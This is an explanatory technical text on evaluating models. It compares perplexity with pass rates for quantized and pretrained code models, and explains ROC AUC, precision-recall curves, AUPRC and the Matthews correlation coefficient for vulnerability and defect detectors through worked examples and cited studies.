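### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Developers often check the result by measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia text. A large rise in perplexity reveals a broken model, but smaller rises don't reliably show how much coding ability the model has kept.

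*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) examined models in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. The study measured several versions of two small models on WikiText-2 and on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval's 164 tasks. Some versions used calibration, which means running the model on sample text to find the weights that need the most accurate rounding.

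| Version | Perplexity on English | Tasks solved (of 164) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 4-bit | 12.1 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 2-bit, calibrated | 14.4 | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3-bit, calibrated | 72.7 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3-bit, uncalibrated | 333 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 4-bit | 7.2 | 74 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2-bit, calibrated | 10.4 | 37 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2-bit, uncalibrated | 12.3 | 21 |

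Within each model in this table, higher perplexity goes with fewer solved tasks, but the size of the drop differs greatly between the models. At full precision, Qwen's perplexity was 11.5 and Phi's was 6.9. The calibrated 3-bit Qwen had about six times its full-precision perplexity and still solved 76 tasks, while the uncalibrated 2-bit Phi had less than twice its full-precision perplexity and solved 21. The 4-bit Phi also had a lower perplexity on English than the 4-bit Qwen but solved far fewer tasks, although their different tokenizers make the two perplexities hard to compare.

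Calibrating on Python code instead of English barely changed perplexity, but the models solved more tasks. The 3-bit Qwen's perplexity fell from 72.7 to 70.8, and the number of tasks it solved rose from 76 to 89. At 2 bits, perplexity rose slightly, from 14.4 to 14.9, but the number of solved tasks still rose from 106 to 113. Perplexity on English text doesn't measure the code knowledge that calibrating on Python helped to preserve.

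Patodiya also measured the perplexity of five completely broken versions and found it was 27 to 5,700 times that of their originals. A threshold anywhere from 10 to 25 times the original's perplexity would have caught all five without running any generated code. Patodiya chose this range after seeing the results and didn't measure how many working models it would reject.

Experiments outside programming show a similar pattern. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) compared ways of quantizing the values a model calculates while running. Across four models, in 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on factual questions. But at the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23%. Most of the lost answers concerned rare facts,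 which have little effect on average perplexity. If the same holds for code, a quantized model might get the names of rarely used library functions wrong while its perplexity hardly changes, but the study didn't test this.

Perplexity can also rank models incorrectly. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks. Perplexity on English text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification, but not for questions involving calculation, where GPTQ did worse than AWQ despite its better perplexity.

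Versions of a model with similar perplexity can also give many different answers. In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), most versions with roughly 4 to 6 bits had perplexity close to that of the 8-bit model. Accuracy also stayed close to the original. But even the version that agreed most with its original gave a different decision 31.8% of the time. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average, so a team that depends on particular programming tasks should retest those tasks.

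Testing the code that a quantized model writes avoids these problems. In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) applied six 4-bit quantization methods to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B and measured pass rates in Python and Java. Quantization mostly preserved pass rates, but results varied by method. AQLM consistently matched or beat the original models, while QuIP# reduced pass rates the most, especially on complex prompts.

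### When perplexity is the right measure

Perplexity is well suited to monitoring pretraining because training directly minimises its logarithm. Xu and colleagues could tell that PolyCoder needed more training because its loss on held-out code was still falling when they stopped after 150,000 steps. Pass rates are less useful for a small or partly trained model that solves almost nothing. The smallest PolyCoder model passed 2.1% of the time on HumanEval, where each task accounts for 0.6 percentage points.

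Loss is also stable across samples. Huang and colleagues tested models on three separate samples of web text, each with 131 million characters, and a model's bits per character typically varied by only about 0.002. A smaller sample may be enough, since the correlation with knowledge benchmarks stopped improving at around 3 million characters.

Developers can use the loss of a small model to plan a larger one. Yuan and colleagues predicted the loss of each Qwen3 model from that of another size, with errors within 3% on English documents. For the older Qwen1.5 family, they predicted the loss of the 72-billion-parameter model from that of the 0.5-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.5%. A developer who uses a predicted loss to estimate the pass rate also has to account for the error in the relationship between loss and pass rate.

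A developer can choose training data by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their loss on the same unseen code. Loss may also reveal uneven data quality during a single training run. Yuan and colleagues measured the loss of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, at several points in training. Its loss on mixed text fell by 0.02 bits per token between 1.5 and 2 trillion training tokens, and by 0.16 bits over the next half trillion. They attribute the difference to varying data quality, though they didn't test that explanation.

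The choice of test files matters because a mixture containing more C will probably do better on C files. Lowering loss on a narrow kind of text can even reduce general ability. In *SigmaScale* (2026), training compressed models further on WikiText-2 improved their perplexity but lowered their overall benchmark performance. A developer should therefore use perplexity to narrow down the mixtures and pass rates to choose among the best ones.

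Perplexity is also useful for programming languages that have no good benchmark, because it requires only unseen files, while a pass rate requires tasks, tests and a working environment in which to run the programs. Xu and colleagues used perplexity to compare models in 12 languages and found differences that HumanEval, which covers only Python, would not have shown. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, predicted C better than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with a perplexity of 2.37 against 2.82, but both models scored 2.92 on Rust.

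Comparing models in a language without a benchmark still requires BPC or another common unit. Xuyang and colleagues also found a poor fit for SQL, so a link measured mainly on Python may not hold in other languages. If two models have similar BPC in a language without a benchmark, even a small set of hand-written tests would be a better basis for choosing between them.

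## Why can a high ROC AUC go with mostly false alarms, and does the precision-recall curve fix this?

ROC AUC compares vulnerable and safe functions one pair at a time, so it doesn't reflect how heavily safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones. The example detector has an AUC of 0.96 if its scores follow normal distributions, yet when 1% of functions are vulnerable, 86% of the functions it flags are safe. A precision-recall curve shows those false alarms directly, but the area under it (AUPRC) is harder to interpret because it depends on the share of functions that are vulnerable and gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

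### Building the ROC curve

Suppose a detector scores ten functions, two of them vulnerable, and the vulnerable ones get the second- and eighth-highest scores. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score, so the detector flags nothing.

Lowering the threshold past one function at a time traces the curve. When the threshold passes a vulnerable function, recall rises by 1/2, because there are two of them, and the curve goes up. When it passes a safe function, the false positive rate rises by 1/8 and the curve goes right.

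| Functions flagged | Newly flagged | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 |
| Rank 1 | Safe | 0.125 | 0 |
| Ranks 1 to 2 | Vulnerable | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Ranks 1 to 7 | Five safe | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ranks 1 to 8 | Vulnerable | 0.75 | 1 |
| All ten | Two safe | 1 | 1 |

If a detector ranked both vulnerable functions first, its ROC curve would go straight up and then right, and the area under it would be 1. A detector that guesses at random flags vulnerable and safe functions at the same rate on average, so its average curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5.

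### Why the area is a probability

Let P be the number of vulnerable functions and N the number of safe ones. Each safe function adds a step to the right of width 1/N, and the area under that step is a thin column. The column's height is the recall at that point, which is the share of vulnerable functions that score higher than this safe function. If a₁ vulnerable functions score higher than safe function 1, a₂ higher than safe function 2, and so on, the columns add up to:

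AUC = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / (P × N)

The numerator counts the pairs of one vulnerable and one safe function in which the vulnerable one scores higher, and P × N is the total number of vulnerable-safe pairs. The area is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A tie counts as half, because the threshold passes both functions at once and the curve takes a diagonal step.

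In the ten-function case, the vulnerable function at rank 2 outscores seven of the eight safe ones, and the one at rank 8 outscores two. The vulnerable function scores higher in 9 of the 16 vulnerable-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.563.

The example detector's confusion matrix gives only one point on the ROC curve, a false positive rate of 0.05 with a recall of 0.80, and the other points depend on the scores. Suppose the scores of vulnerable and safe functions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A false positive rate of 5% puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average safe score, and a recall of 80% puts it 0.842 below the average vulnerable score, so the averages are 2.486 standard deviations apart. In the same units, the difference between a random vulnerable score and a random safe score has an average of 2.486 and a standard deviation of √2. The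 ROC AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which equals the probability that a standard normal variable is below 2.486 / √2 = 1.758, or 0.96.

Joining the one known point to the corners with straight lines gives 0.875 instead. A paper that calculates AUC from yes/no decisions, not the underlying scores, reports this kind of lower figure.

### From a good ranking to mostly false alarms

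ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence, but precision does. The example detector has an AUC of 0.96 both at 1% prevalence and on a balanced test set of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions. Its precision is 14% at 1% prevalence and 94% on the balanced set, where it flags 80 vulnerable functions and 5 safe ones.

More than half of a detector's flags are right only if its recall divided by its false positive rate exceeds the number of safe functions per vulnerable one. That number is 1 on the balanced set and 99 at 1% prevalence. The example detector's ratio is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, so most of its flags are right on the balanced set but wrong at 1% prevalence.

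Recall can't exceed 1, so at 1% prevalence the false positive rate must be below 1/99, or about 1%, for most flags to be right. Only the leftmost 1% of the ROC plot meets that condition. AUC is the average recall over the whole width of the plot, so 99% of it comes from thresholds at which most flags are false, even for a detector that finds every flaw.

A stricter threshold can move the example detector into that narrow strip. The next table keeps the same normal distributions, so the AUC is the same.

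| False positive rate | Recall | Flaws found (of 100) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27% | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.5% | 46% | 46 | 50 | 48% |
| 1% | 56% | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 20% | 95% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |

Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% loses 34 flaws and saves 445 reviews of safe code.

Some rankings with a high AUC have no threshold at which most flagged functions are vulnerable. Suppose a detector gives its 198 highest scores to safe functions, ranks all 100 vulnerable functions next, and puts the other 9,702 safe functions below them. Every vulnerable function outscores 98% of the safe ones, so the AUC is 0.98. A reviewer who starts at the top reads 198 safe functions before reaching a vulnerable one.

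### Evidence from defect prediction

Researchers who predict defects in software modules have argued about this since at least 2007, when Menzies, Greenwald and Frank published classifiers for NASA projects and reported only recall and the false positive rate. One project, PC2, has 5,589 modules, of which 23 are defective. The classifier found 72% of the defective modules with a false positive rate of 14%. Gray, Bowes and colleagues point out in *Further Thoughts on Precision* that it therefore flagged about 796 modules to find about 17 defective ones, a precision of 2%. An ROC curve drawn as straight lines through the classifier's one point has an AUC of 0.79.

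Menzies and colleagues had replied to earlier critics that detectors in software engineering rarely reach high precision and can be useful without it. The PC2 figures give this some support, because a team that read one module in seven would find about three quarters of the defects. But Gray and colleagues obtained the same confusion matrix by sorting the modules by length and flagging the longest 796. The classifier did no better than a line count on this project and on two of the other seven.

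Gray and colleagues also calculated the precision that a classifier with perfect recall and a 5% false positive rate would have on 13 NASA data sets. Precision would be 95% on KC4, where 49% of modules are defective, 59% on PC1, where 6.9% are defective, and 8% on PC2, where 0.4% are defective.

The detector with the higher AUC can also be the wrong choice when two ROC curves cross. Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2025), in *Software Defect Prediction evaluation*, built two models for ivy 2.0, a Java project in which 11.4% of modules are faulty. One model used the average complexity of a module's methods and had an AUC of 0.738, while the other used the number of other modules that a module depends on and had an AUC of 0.668. Yet the dependency model had the higher curve wherever the false positive rate was below 11.4%. The complexity model's larger area came from thresholds that flag more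 sound modules than most teams would want to read. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, conclude that AUC can't be used to decide between such models, because a team deploys one classifier and not the whole curve.

Morasca and Lavazza (2020), in *On the assessment of software defect prediction models via ROC curves*, proposed measuring only the relevant part of the ROC plot. Their baseline flags each module at random, with a probability equal to the prevalence, so on average its recall and false positive rate both equal the prevalence. The relevant region contains the points with a higher recall and a lower false positive rate than this baseline. The Ratio of Relevant Areas is the share of that region under the ROC curve.

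At 1% prevalence, the relevant region is a strip along the left edge that covers about 1% of the plot. If the false positive rate is below the prevalence, there are also always fewer false alarms than vulnerable functions. The example detector's usual threshold, which gives 495 false alarms for 100 vulnerable functions, lies outside the region, while the stricter threshold, which gives 50, lies inside it.

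Morasca and Lavazza built a model for each of 67 data sets. For jedit 4.3, a text editor with 2% faulty modules, AUC was 0.90, which a common guide calls outstanding. The ROC curve covered 35% of the relevant region, but only 2% of a stricter region where MCC is at least 0.4. For the 13 models with an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8, which the same guide calls acceptable, coverage of the stricter region was zero to two decimal places.

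The study is better evidence about the measures than about defect prediction itself. Sixteen of the 67 models separated the classes perfectly, probably because the models had 20 inputs and some data sets had only a few dozen modules. The region's boundaries are also a choice. Lavazza and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that a manager who thinks a missed fault is far more expensive than a wasted review may sensibly pick a threshold outside the region.

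### AUC against MCC at different prevalences

Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2023), in *On the Reliability of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, calculated how AUC changes with prevalence when a detector's MCC stays constant. They drew ROC curves on which every point has the same MCC and measured the area under each.

| MCC at every point | AUC at 50% prevalence | AUC at 10% | AUC at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
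| 0.1 | 0.578 | 0.630 | 0.824 |
| 0.2 | 0.656 | 0.745 | 0.936 |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.936 | 0.992 |

An MCC of 0.3, a medium correlation, corresponds to an "acceptable" AUC on balanced data and an "outstanding" one at 1% prevalence. Real models show the same effect. Lavazza and colleagues built one model for the web server Tomcat, where 9% of modules are faulty, and one for the library xalan 2.6, where 46% are. Both had an AUC of 0.79. A ROC curve with that area and the same MCC at every point would have an MCC of just under 0.24 for Tomcat and 0.38 for xalan.

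They then took the AUC results that Uchigaki and colleagues published in 2012 for models trained on one NASA project and tested on another, and converted them to MCC. On PC2, the least defective project, AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.86 and the corresponding MCC from 0.08 to 0.09. On MC2, where 32% of modules are defective, AUC was lower, at 0.61 to 0.65, but MCC was higher, at 0.13 to 0.18. The conversions are approximate because MCC varies along a real ROC curve.

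Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2024), in *An experience in the evaluation of fault prediction*, repeated an earlier fault-prediction study to see whether the pattern held for a wider set of actual models. AUC agreed with MCC on fairly balanced data but was much more optimistic than MCC on imbalanced data. The Ratio of Relevant Areas agreed better with MCC and changed only moderately with prevalence. They add that generalising these conclusions needs more research.

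When AUC and MCC disagree, that alone doesn't show which one is misleading. MCC shrinks towards 0 as the positive class becomes rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The 2025 paper therefore calls AUC over-optimistic and MCC over-pessimistic at extreme prevalences, and finds neither reliable there on its own. Whether MCC should replace AUC is a separate dispute.

### Thresholds on the curve

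A plain ROC curve doesn't show which threshold produces which point. Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2026) show in *Evaluating Software Defect Prediction Models via the Area Under the ROC Curve* that a model with a high AUC doesn't necessarily beat a random model on both recall and false positive rate at every threshold. For instance, the example detector has a false positive rate of 5% at its usual threshold, while a random model that flags 1% of functions has a rate of 1%.

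Requiring a detector to be "better at every threshold" is too strict a test of quality, since any detector flags everything at a threshold of zero. The finding matters because a high AUC can lead a team to think that any reasonable threshold will work. Lavazza and colleagues recommend marking the thresholds on the curve or plotting both rates against the threshold.

The 2025 paper illustrates what such marks add with its data set for ant 1.3, a Java build tool, in which 20 of the 125 modules are faulty.

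| Threshold | Faulty modules missed (of 20) | False alarms (of 105 sound modules) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.17 | 7 | 16 |

A team that kept the usual threshold of about 0.5 would miss four fifths of the faulty modules. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.17 would catch one more fault but add nine more false alarms.

Performance measures may not be enough to show whether a model saves money. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, a 2021 study of defect prediction, found no general relationship between any of the measures it tested and savings. Even the best model had a chance of saving money in only 63% of cases. The study recommends calculating costs directly when economic performance matters.

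Papers on security tools still use AUC to handle imbalanced data. For example, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it particularly suitable for such data in *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information*. Their tool, VPFinder, looks for commits (recorded code changes) that fix vulnerabilities. In one test, 300 of 88,156 Java commits (0.34%) were such fixes, and VPFinder's AUC was 0.95. If the scores were normally distributed, that AUC would mean about 226 fixes found and 4,393 false alarms at a false positive rate of 5%.

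The other published figures suggest that VPFinder does much better than that at its actual threshold, but they leave its recall unclear. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.998 because Chen and colleagues averaged each measure over the two classes, weighted by class size, which gives the ordinary commits 99.7% of the weight. A tool that flagged nothing would have a weighted recall of 0.997. The three figures are consistent with a tool that finds 120 fixes with no false alarms, and also with one that finds 240 fixes with 90 false alarms. Precision and recall for the fixes alone would distinguish these cases.

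### What AUC is good for

AUC does not change with prevalence, because neither recall nor the false positive rate does. A researcher can therefore measure AUC on a balanced test set and expect about the same value on a skewed one, as long as the vulnerable functions in both sets come from the same population and so do the safe functions. If the balanced set contains only safe functions that are easy to recognise, its AUC will be too high.

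AUC also needs no threshold, which helps when developers compare detectors before anyone knows how many warnings a team can review, or when a threshold chosen on validation data might not suit the test data, as happened with CodeBERT on LibPNG. The 2025 paper objects to the usual phrase "threshold independent" because AUC depends on all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If 10% of modules are faulty, a practitioner might flag every module with a predicted probability above 5% or 10%, but would hardly set the threshold at 80%.

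The evidence from defect prediction is mostly about judging whether a single AUC value is good or poor. For comparing two models on the same data, Lavazza and colleagues found in 2023 that, at a given prevalence, a higher constant MCC always goes with a higher AUC. This holds exactly only for their constant-MCC curves, and the ivy 2.0 models show how AUC and MCC can disagree when curves cross.

### Partial AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

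Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average recall over the range. For the example detector, the average recall is about 0.43 for false positive rates from 0 to 1%, and 0.96 over the whole plot. Morasca and Lavazza's ratio applies the same idea to a region that depends on prevalence.

Two invented detectors show what partial AUC can reveal. Both score the 10,000 functions, 100 of which are vulnerable. The "early finder" ranks 50 of the vulnerable functions above everything else and orders the rest at random. The "safe-code filter" ranks half of the safe functions below everything else and orders the rest at random.

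| | Early finder | Safe-code filter |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average recall up to a false positive rate of 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Vulnerable functions in the top 50 | 50 | About 1 |
| Functions to review to find every flaw | Nearly all 10,000 | 5,050 at most |

A team with time for 50 reviews needs the early finder, while a team that must not miss any flaw would choose the safe-code filter, which lets it skip 4,950 functions without risk. The early finder and the filter have equal AUCs, so AUC doesn't show this difference. A partial AUC for low false positive rates shows only the early finder's advantage.

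Recall at a fixed low false positive rate is simpler to explain. The example detector's recall is 46% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Like AUC, this figure does not depend on prevalence, but it describes a threshold that a team might use.

The limit on the false positive rate should depend on how many false alarms the team can accept. If 1% of functions are vulnerable, half of all flags are correct when the false positive rate equals recall divided by 99. A detector with 46% recall would therefore need a false positive rate of about 0.46%. If only one function in 500 were vulnerable, the same detector would need a rate of about 0.09%.

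Measuring such low rates requires many safe functions in the test set. With 100 safe functions, one false alarm is a rate of 1%, so a small balanced test can't measure a rate of 0.5%. With 9,900 safe functions, 0.5% is about 50 false alarms, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. The choice of limit also affects the ranking of detectors whose curves cross, so researchers should fix it before they see the results.

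### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. At 1% prevalence, the example detector has a precision of 73% at 27% recall, 48% at 46% recall and 14% at 80% recall. The ROC curve squeezes the false alarms at these thresholds into its left edge, while the precision-recall curve spreads them across the whole plot. Gray and colleagues recommend precision-recall curves for defect prediction because defective modules are usually rare.

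AUPRC summarises the curve in one number. Researchers usually estimate it by average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each positive item's rank. In the ten-function case, the two vulnerable functions rank second and eighth, where precision is 1/2 and 2/8, so average precision is (1/2 + 2/8) / 2 = 0.375.

Many papers state that AUPRC is a better measure than AUC when the positive class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. Their argument starts from a theorem that writes both areas in the same form:

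AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Here t is the score of a positive item, and both averages are over all positive items. FPR(t) is the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and flagged(t) is the share of all items, positive and negative, that the detector flags at that threshold.

A vulnerable function with score t outscores a share 1 − FPR(t) of the safe functions, and AUC is the average of this share over all vulnerable functions. Each vulnerable function raises recall by the same amount, so AUPRC is the average of the precision at their scores. Precision is 1 minus the share of flags that are false. False flags make up (1 − prevalence) × FPR(t) of all functions, and dividing by flagged(t) gives their share of the flags.

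Both formulas hold for the ten functions if flagged(t) includes the vulnerable function itself. The false positive rate is 1/8 at rank 2 and 6/8 at rank 8, which average 0.4375, so AUC is 1 − 0.4375 = 0.5625. The detector flags 0.2 of the functions at rank 2 and 0.8 at rank 8. Dividing each false positive rate by the share flagged gives 0.625 and 0.9375, which average 0.781. Multiplying this average by 0.8, the share of safe functions, gives 0.625, so AUPRC is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

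AUC therefore gives the false positive rate equal weight at every threshold set by a vulnerable function's score, while AUPRC gives it more weight at thresholds where the detector flags fewer functions. The example detector flags 5.75% of functions at its usual threshold and 0.96% at the stricter one, so in AUPRC a given false positive rate has six times as much weight at the stricter threshold.

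### Is AUPRC better when the positive class is rare?

McDermott and colleagues' second theorem is about single corrections to a ranking. If a vulnerable function ranks directly below a safe one and an improved detector swaps them, AUC rises by the same amount wherever the swap happens, because exactly one more pair is in the right order. AUPRC rises more if the swap happens near the top of the ranking.

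| Ranks of the two vulnerable functions | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.625 | 0.393 |

Moving either vulnerable function up one place raises AUC to 0.625. Average precision rises by 0.25 when the higher-ranked function moves up, but by only 0.018, about a fourteenth as much, when the lower-ranked one does.

Which of these behaviours is preferable depends on how people will use the ranking. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed positives and only the highest-ranked items get attention, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend AUC when missed positives are worse, as in early cancer screening, because the corrections that matter are then low in the ranking. They also recommend it when nobody yet knows how people will use the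 model. None of these conditions involves prevalence. They add that researchers may well report both measures, or the full curves, and that the choice matters most for selecting and tuning models.

They also answer the complaint that AUC looks misleadingly high on imbalanced data. In their view, this affects how people interpret a single score, while the choice between two models depends on whether the measure gives higher scores for the right improvements. The jedit 4.3 result is a problem of interpretation, but the ivy 2.0 result is a problem of model choice, since AUC selects a model that is worse at the thresholds of interest.

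Prevalence matters indirectly in code review. When vulnerable functions are rare, a team with limited time can read only the top of the ranking, which AUPRC weights most heavily. The early finder and the safe-code filter both have an AUC of 0.75, but their average precision is about 0.51 and 0.02 respectively. The reason to prefer AUPRC here is still the limited reviewing time. AUPRC would be a poor metric for a team that has to check a safety-critical program for every flaw, however rare the flaws are.

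To see how the general claim spread, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with language models, and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The source cited most often says that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve under imbalance, but not that the area under it is a better measure for comparing models. Gray and colleagues' case for precision is likewise a stronger reason to show the curve, or precision at a stated threshold, than to report AUPRC.

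AUPRC can also favour groups with more positives. Suppose a data set contains two groups, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the one with fewer positives. A third theorem shows that as positives in that group become very rare, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only examples from the other group.

McDermott and colleagues simulated this with two groups whose positive rates were 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. When they chose by AUPRC, the AUC of the 5% group rose and that of the 1% group fell. Choosing by AUC raised both. On four real data sets about people, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, and AUPRC favored the higher-rate group more as the gap between the rates grew. None of the data concerned software, but vulnerability data sets often combine projects with very different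 flaw rates. Tuning a detector for AUPRC on such a mixture could improve it mainly on the projects with the highest flaw rates.

A few functions can also have a large effect on average precision when the test set has few positives. In the Asterisk test set that Guo and colleagues used, nine functions were vulnerable. Moving the highest-ranked vulnerable function from second place to first would add 0.056 to average precision and less than 0.0001 to AUC.

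### Comparing AUPRC across data sets

A random detector's AUPRC equals the prevalence, the share of functions that are vulnerable, so an AUPRC that is excellent on one data set can be no better than chance on another. The next table varies only the prevalence and keeps the example detector's score distributions fixed.

| Prevalence | AUC | AUPRC | AUPRC of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
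| 1% | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

At 1% prevalence, the detector's AUPRC is lower than that of random guessing on a balanced set. Comparing AUPRCs from two papers therefore doesn't show which detector is better if their data sets have different prevalences.

Dividing AUPRC by the prevalence doesn't solve the problem, because the largest possible ratio also changes. A perfect detector reaches 2 times the random value on balanced data and 100 times at 1% prevalence. A fairer comparison uses the ROC curves. At any chosen prevalence, each point on a ROC curve gives a precision:

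precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Adjusting two detectors' precision-recall curves to the same prevalence, for example one vulnerable function in 500, lets researchers compare the curves even if the original test sets had different proportions of vulnerable functions. The result still depends on whether the safe functions in each test set resemble those the detector will be run on.

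## What does the Matthews correlation coefficient add to accuracy and F1?

MCC uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, and random guessing scores 0 on average whatever the share of positive items. The accuracy and F1 of guessing change with that share, so either can be high for a detector with no skill. The choice between F1 and MCC matters most when positive items are common, as in some clone and defect data sets. When positive items are as rare as vulnerabilities in real code, F1 and MCC depend on nearly the same information.

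### The formula

With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two yes/no variables. Let x be 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a safe one, and let y be 1 for a flagged function and 0 for an unflagged one. The correlation is the covariance of x and y divided by the product of their standard deviations.

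For yes/no variables, the covariance is the share of items where both are 1, minus the share expected by chance. Of 10,000 functions, the example detector flags 80 that are vulnerable, a share of 0.008. Since 1% of functions are vulnerable and the detector flags 5.75% of all functions, the share expected by chance is 0.01 × 0.0575 = 0.000575. The covariance is therefore 0.008 − 0.000575 = 0.007425. The standard deviation of a yes/no variable that is 1 for a share s of items is √(s(1 − s)), which gives 0.0995 for x and 0.2328 for y. MCC is 0.007425 / (0.0995 × 0.2328), or 0.32.

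The same steps with letters give the formula. For n items, the covariance is TP/n − (TP + FN)(TP + FP)/n². Since n is the sum of the four counts, this equals (TP × TN − FP × FN)/n². The product of the standard deviations also has n² in its denominator, so n² cancels when one is divided by the other.

The next table compares the example detector with three strategies that need no knowledge of the code.

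| | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Flag nothing | 0.99 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Flag everything | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 (by convention) |
| Flag each function on a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |

Statisticians knew the Matthews correlation coefficient as the phi coefficient long before anyone applied it to classifiers. In the 1880s M. H. Doolittle rated tornado forecasts with a statistic equal to its square, and Udny Yule described the coefficient itself in 1912. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to compare the predicted and observed structure of a protein. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, date its use as a standard measure in machine learning to a proposal by Baldi and colleagues in 2000.

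The chi-square statistic, which is used to test whether two yes/no variables are independent, equals n × MCC², where n is the sample size. For the example detector it is 1,028, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. But on 10,000 functions an MCC of only 0.02 would also be significant, so a significant result is little evidence that a detector is useful.

### Informedness as a check against guessing

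Informedness, or Youden's J, is recall minus the false positive rate. Guessing makes these two rates equal on average, so its average informedness is 0 at any prevalence. Yao and Shepperd (2021) use informedness as a simple benchmark for whether a classifier beats chance in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*.

MCC and informedness always have the same sign, because informedness has the same numerator, TP × TN − FP × FN, divided by the number of positives times the number of negatives. Their sizes can differ greatly. The example detector has an informedness of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 but an MCC of 0.32.

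The example detector's MCC is lower than its informedness because of the false alarms. Informedness is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags minus the share of safe functions that it flags. Markedness is precision minus the share of unflagged functions that are vulnerable, which is 0.139 − 0.002 = 0.137 for this detector. For any detector better than chance, MCC is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness, here √(0.75 × 0.137) = 0.32. A high MCC therefore requires both good separation of the classes and reliable flags. Unlike informedness, MCC changes with prevalence, because markedness does.

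### When a detector flags nothing or everything

If a detector flags nothing, TP and FP are both 0, and the MCC formula becomes 0/0. The same happens when it flags everything. Chicco and Jurman resolve this by replacing the two zeros with a tiny number ε. As ε approaches 0, the numerator shrinks in proportion to ε but the denominator only in proportion to √ε, so MCC approaches 0.

A detector that flags one function at random also has an average MCC of exactly 0. On the example's 10,000 functions, its MCC is 0.0995 if that function is vulnerable, which has a 1% chance, and −0.001 if it is safe.

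MCC is harder to define when the test data also contain only one class. If every function is safe and the detector flags none, Chicco and Jurman set MCC to 1, because every decision is right. This value is a convention, since different ways of replacing the zeros lead to different limits between 0 and 1. Such test data can arise when researchers split a small project into parts and test on each in turn, because a part may contain no defects. The average MCC over the parts then depends partly on the convention in the scoring software.

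### What F1 leaves out

F1 can be written directly in terms of the counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear in it. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* uses three small matrices to show the effect.

| TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.10 |

The classifier in the first row is no better than a coin toss. The second correctly clears 85 of 90 sound components, yet has the same F1. The third is worse than guessing but has the highest F1.

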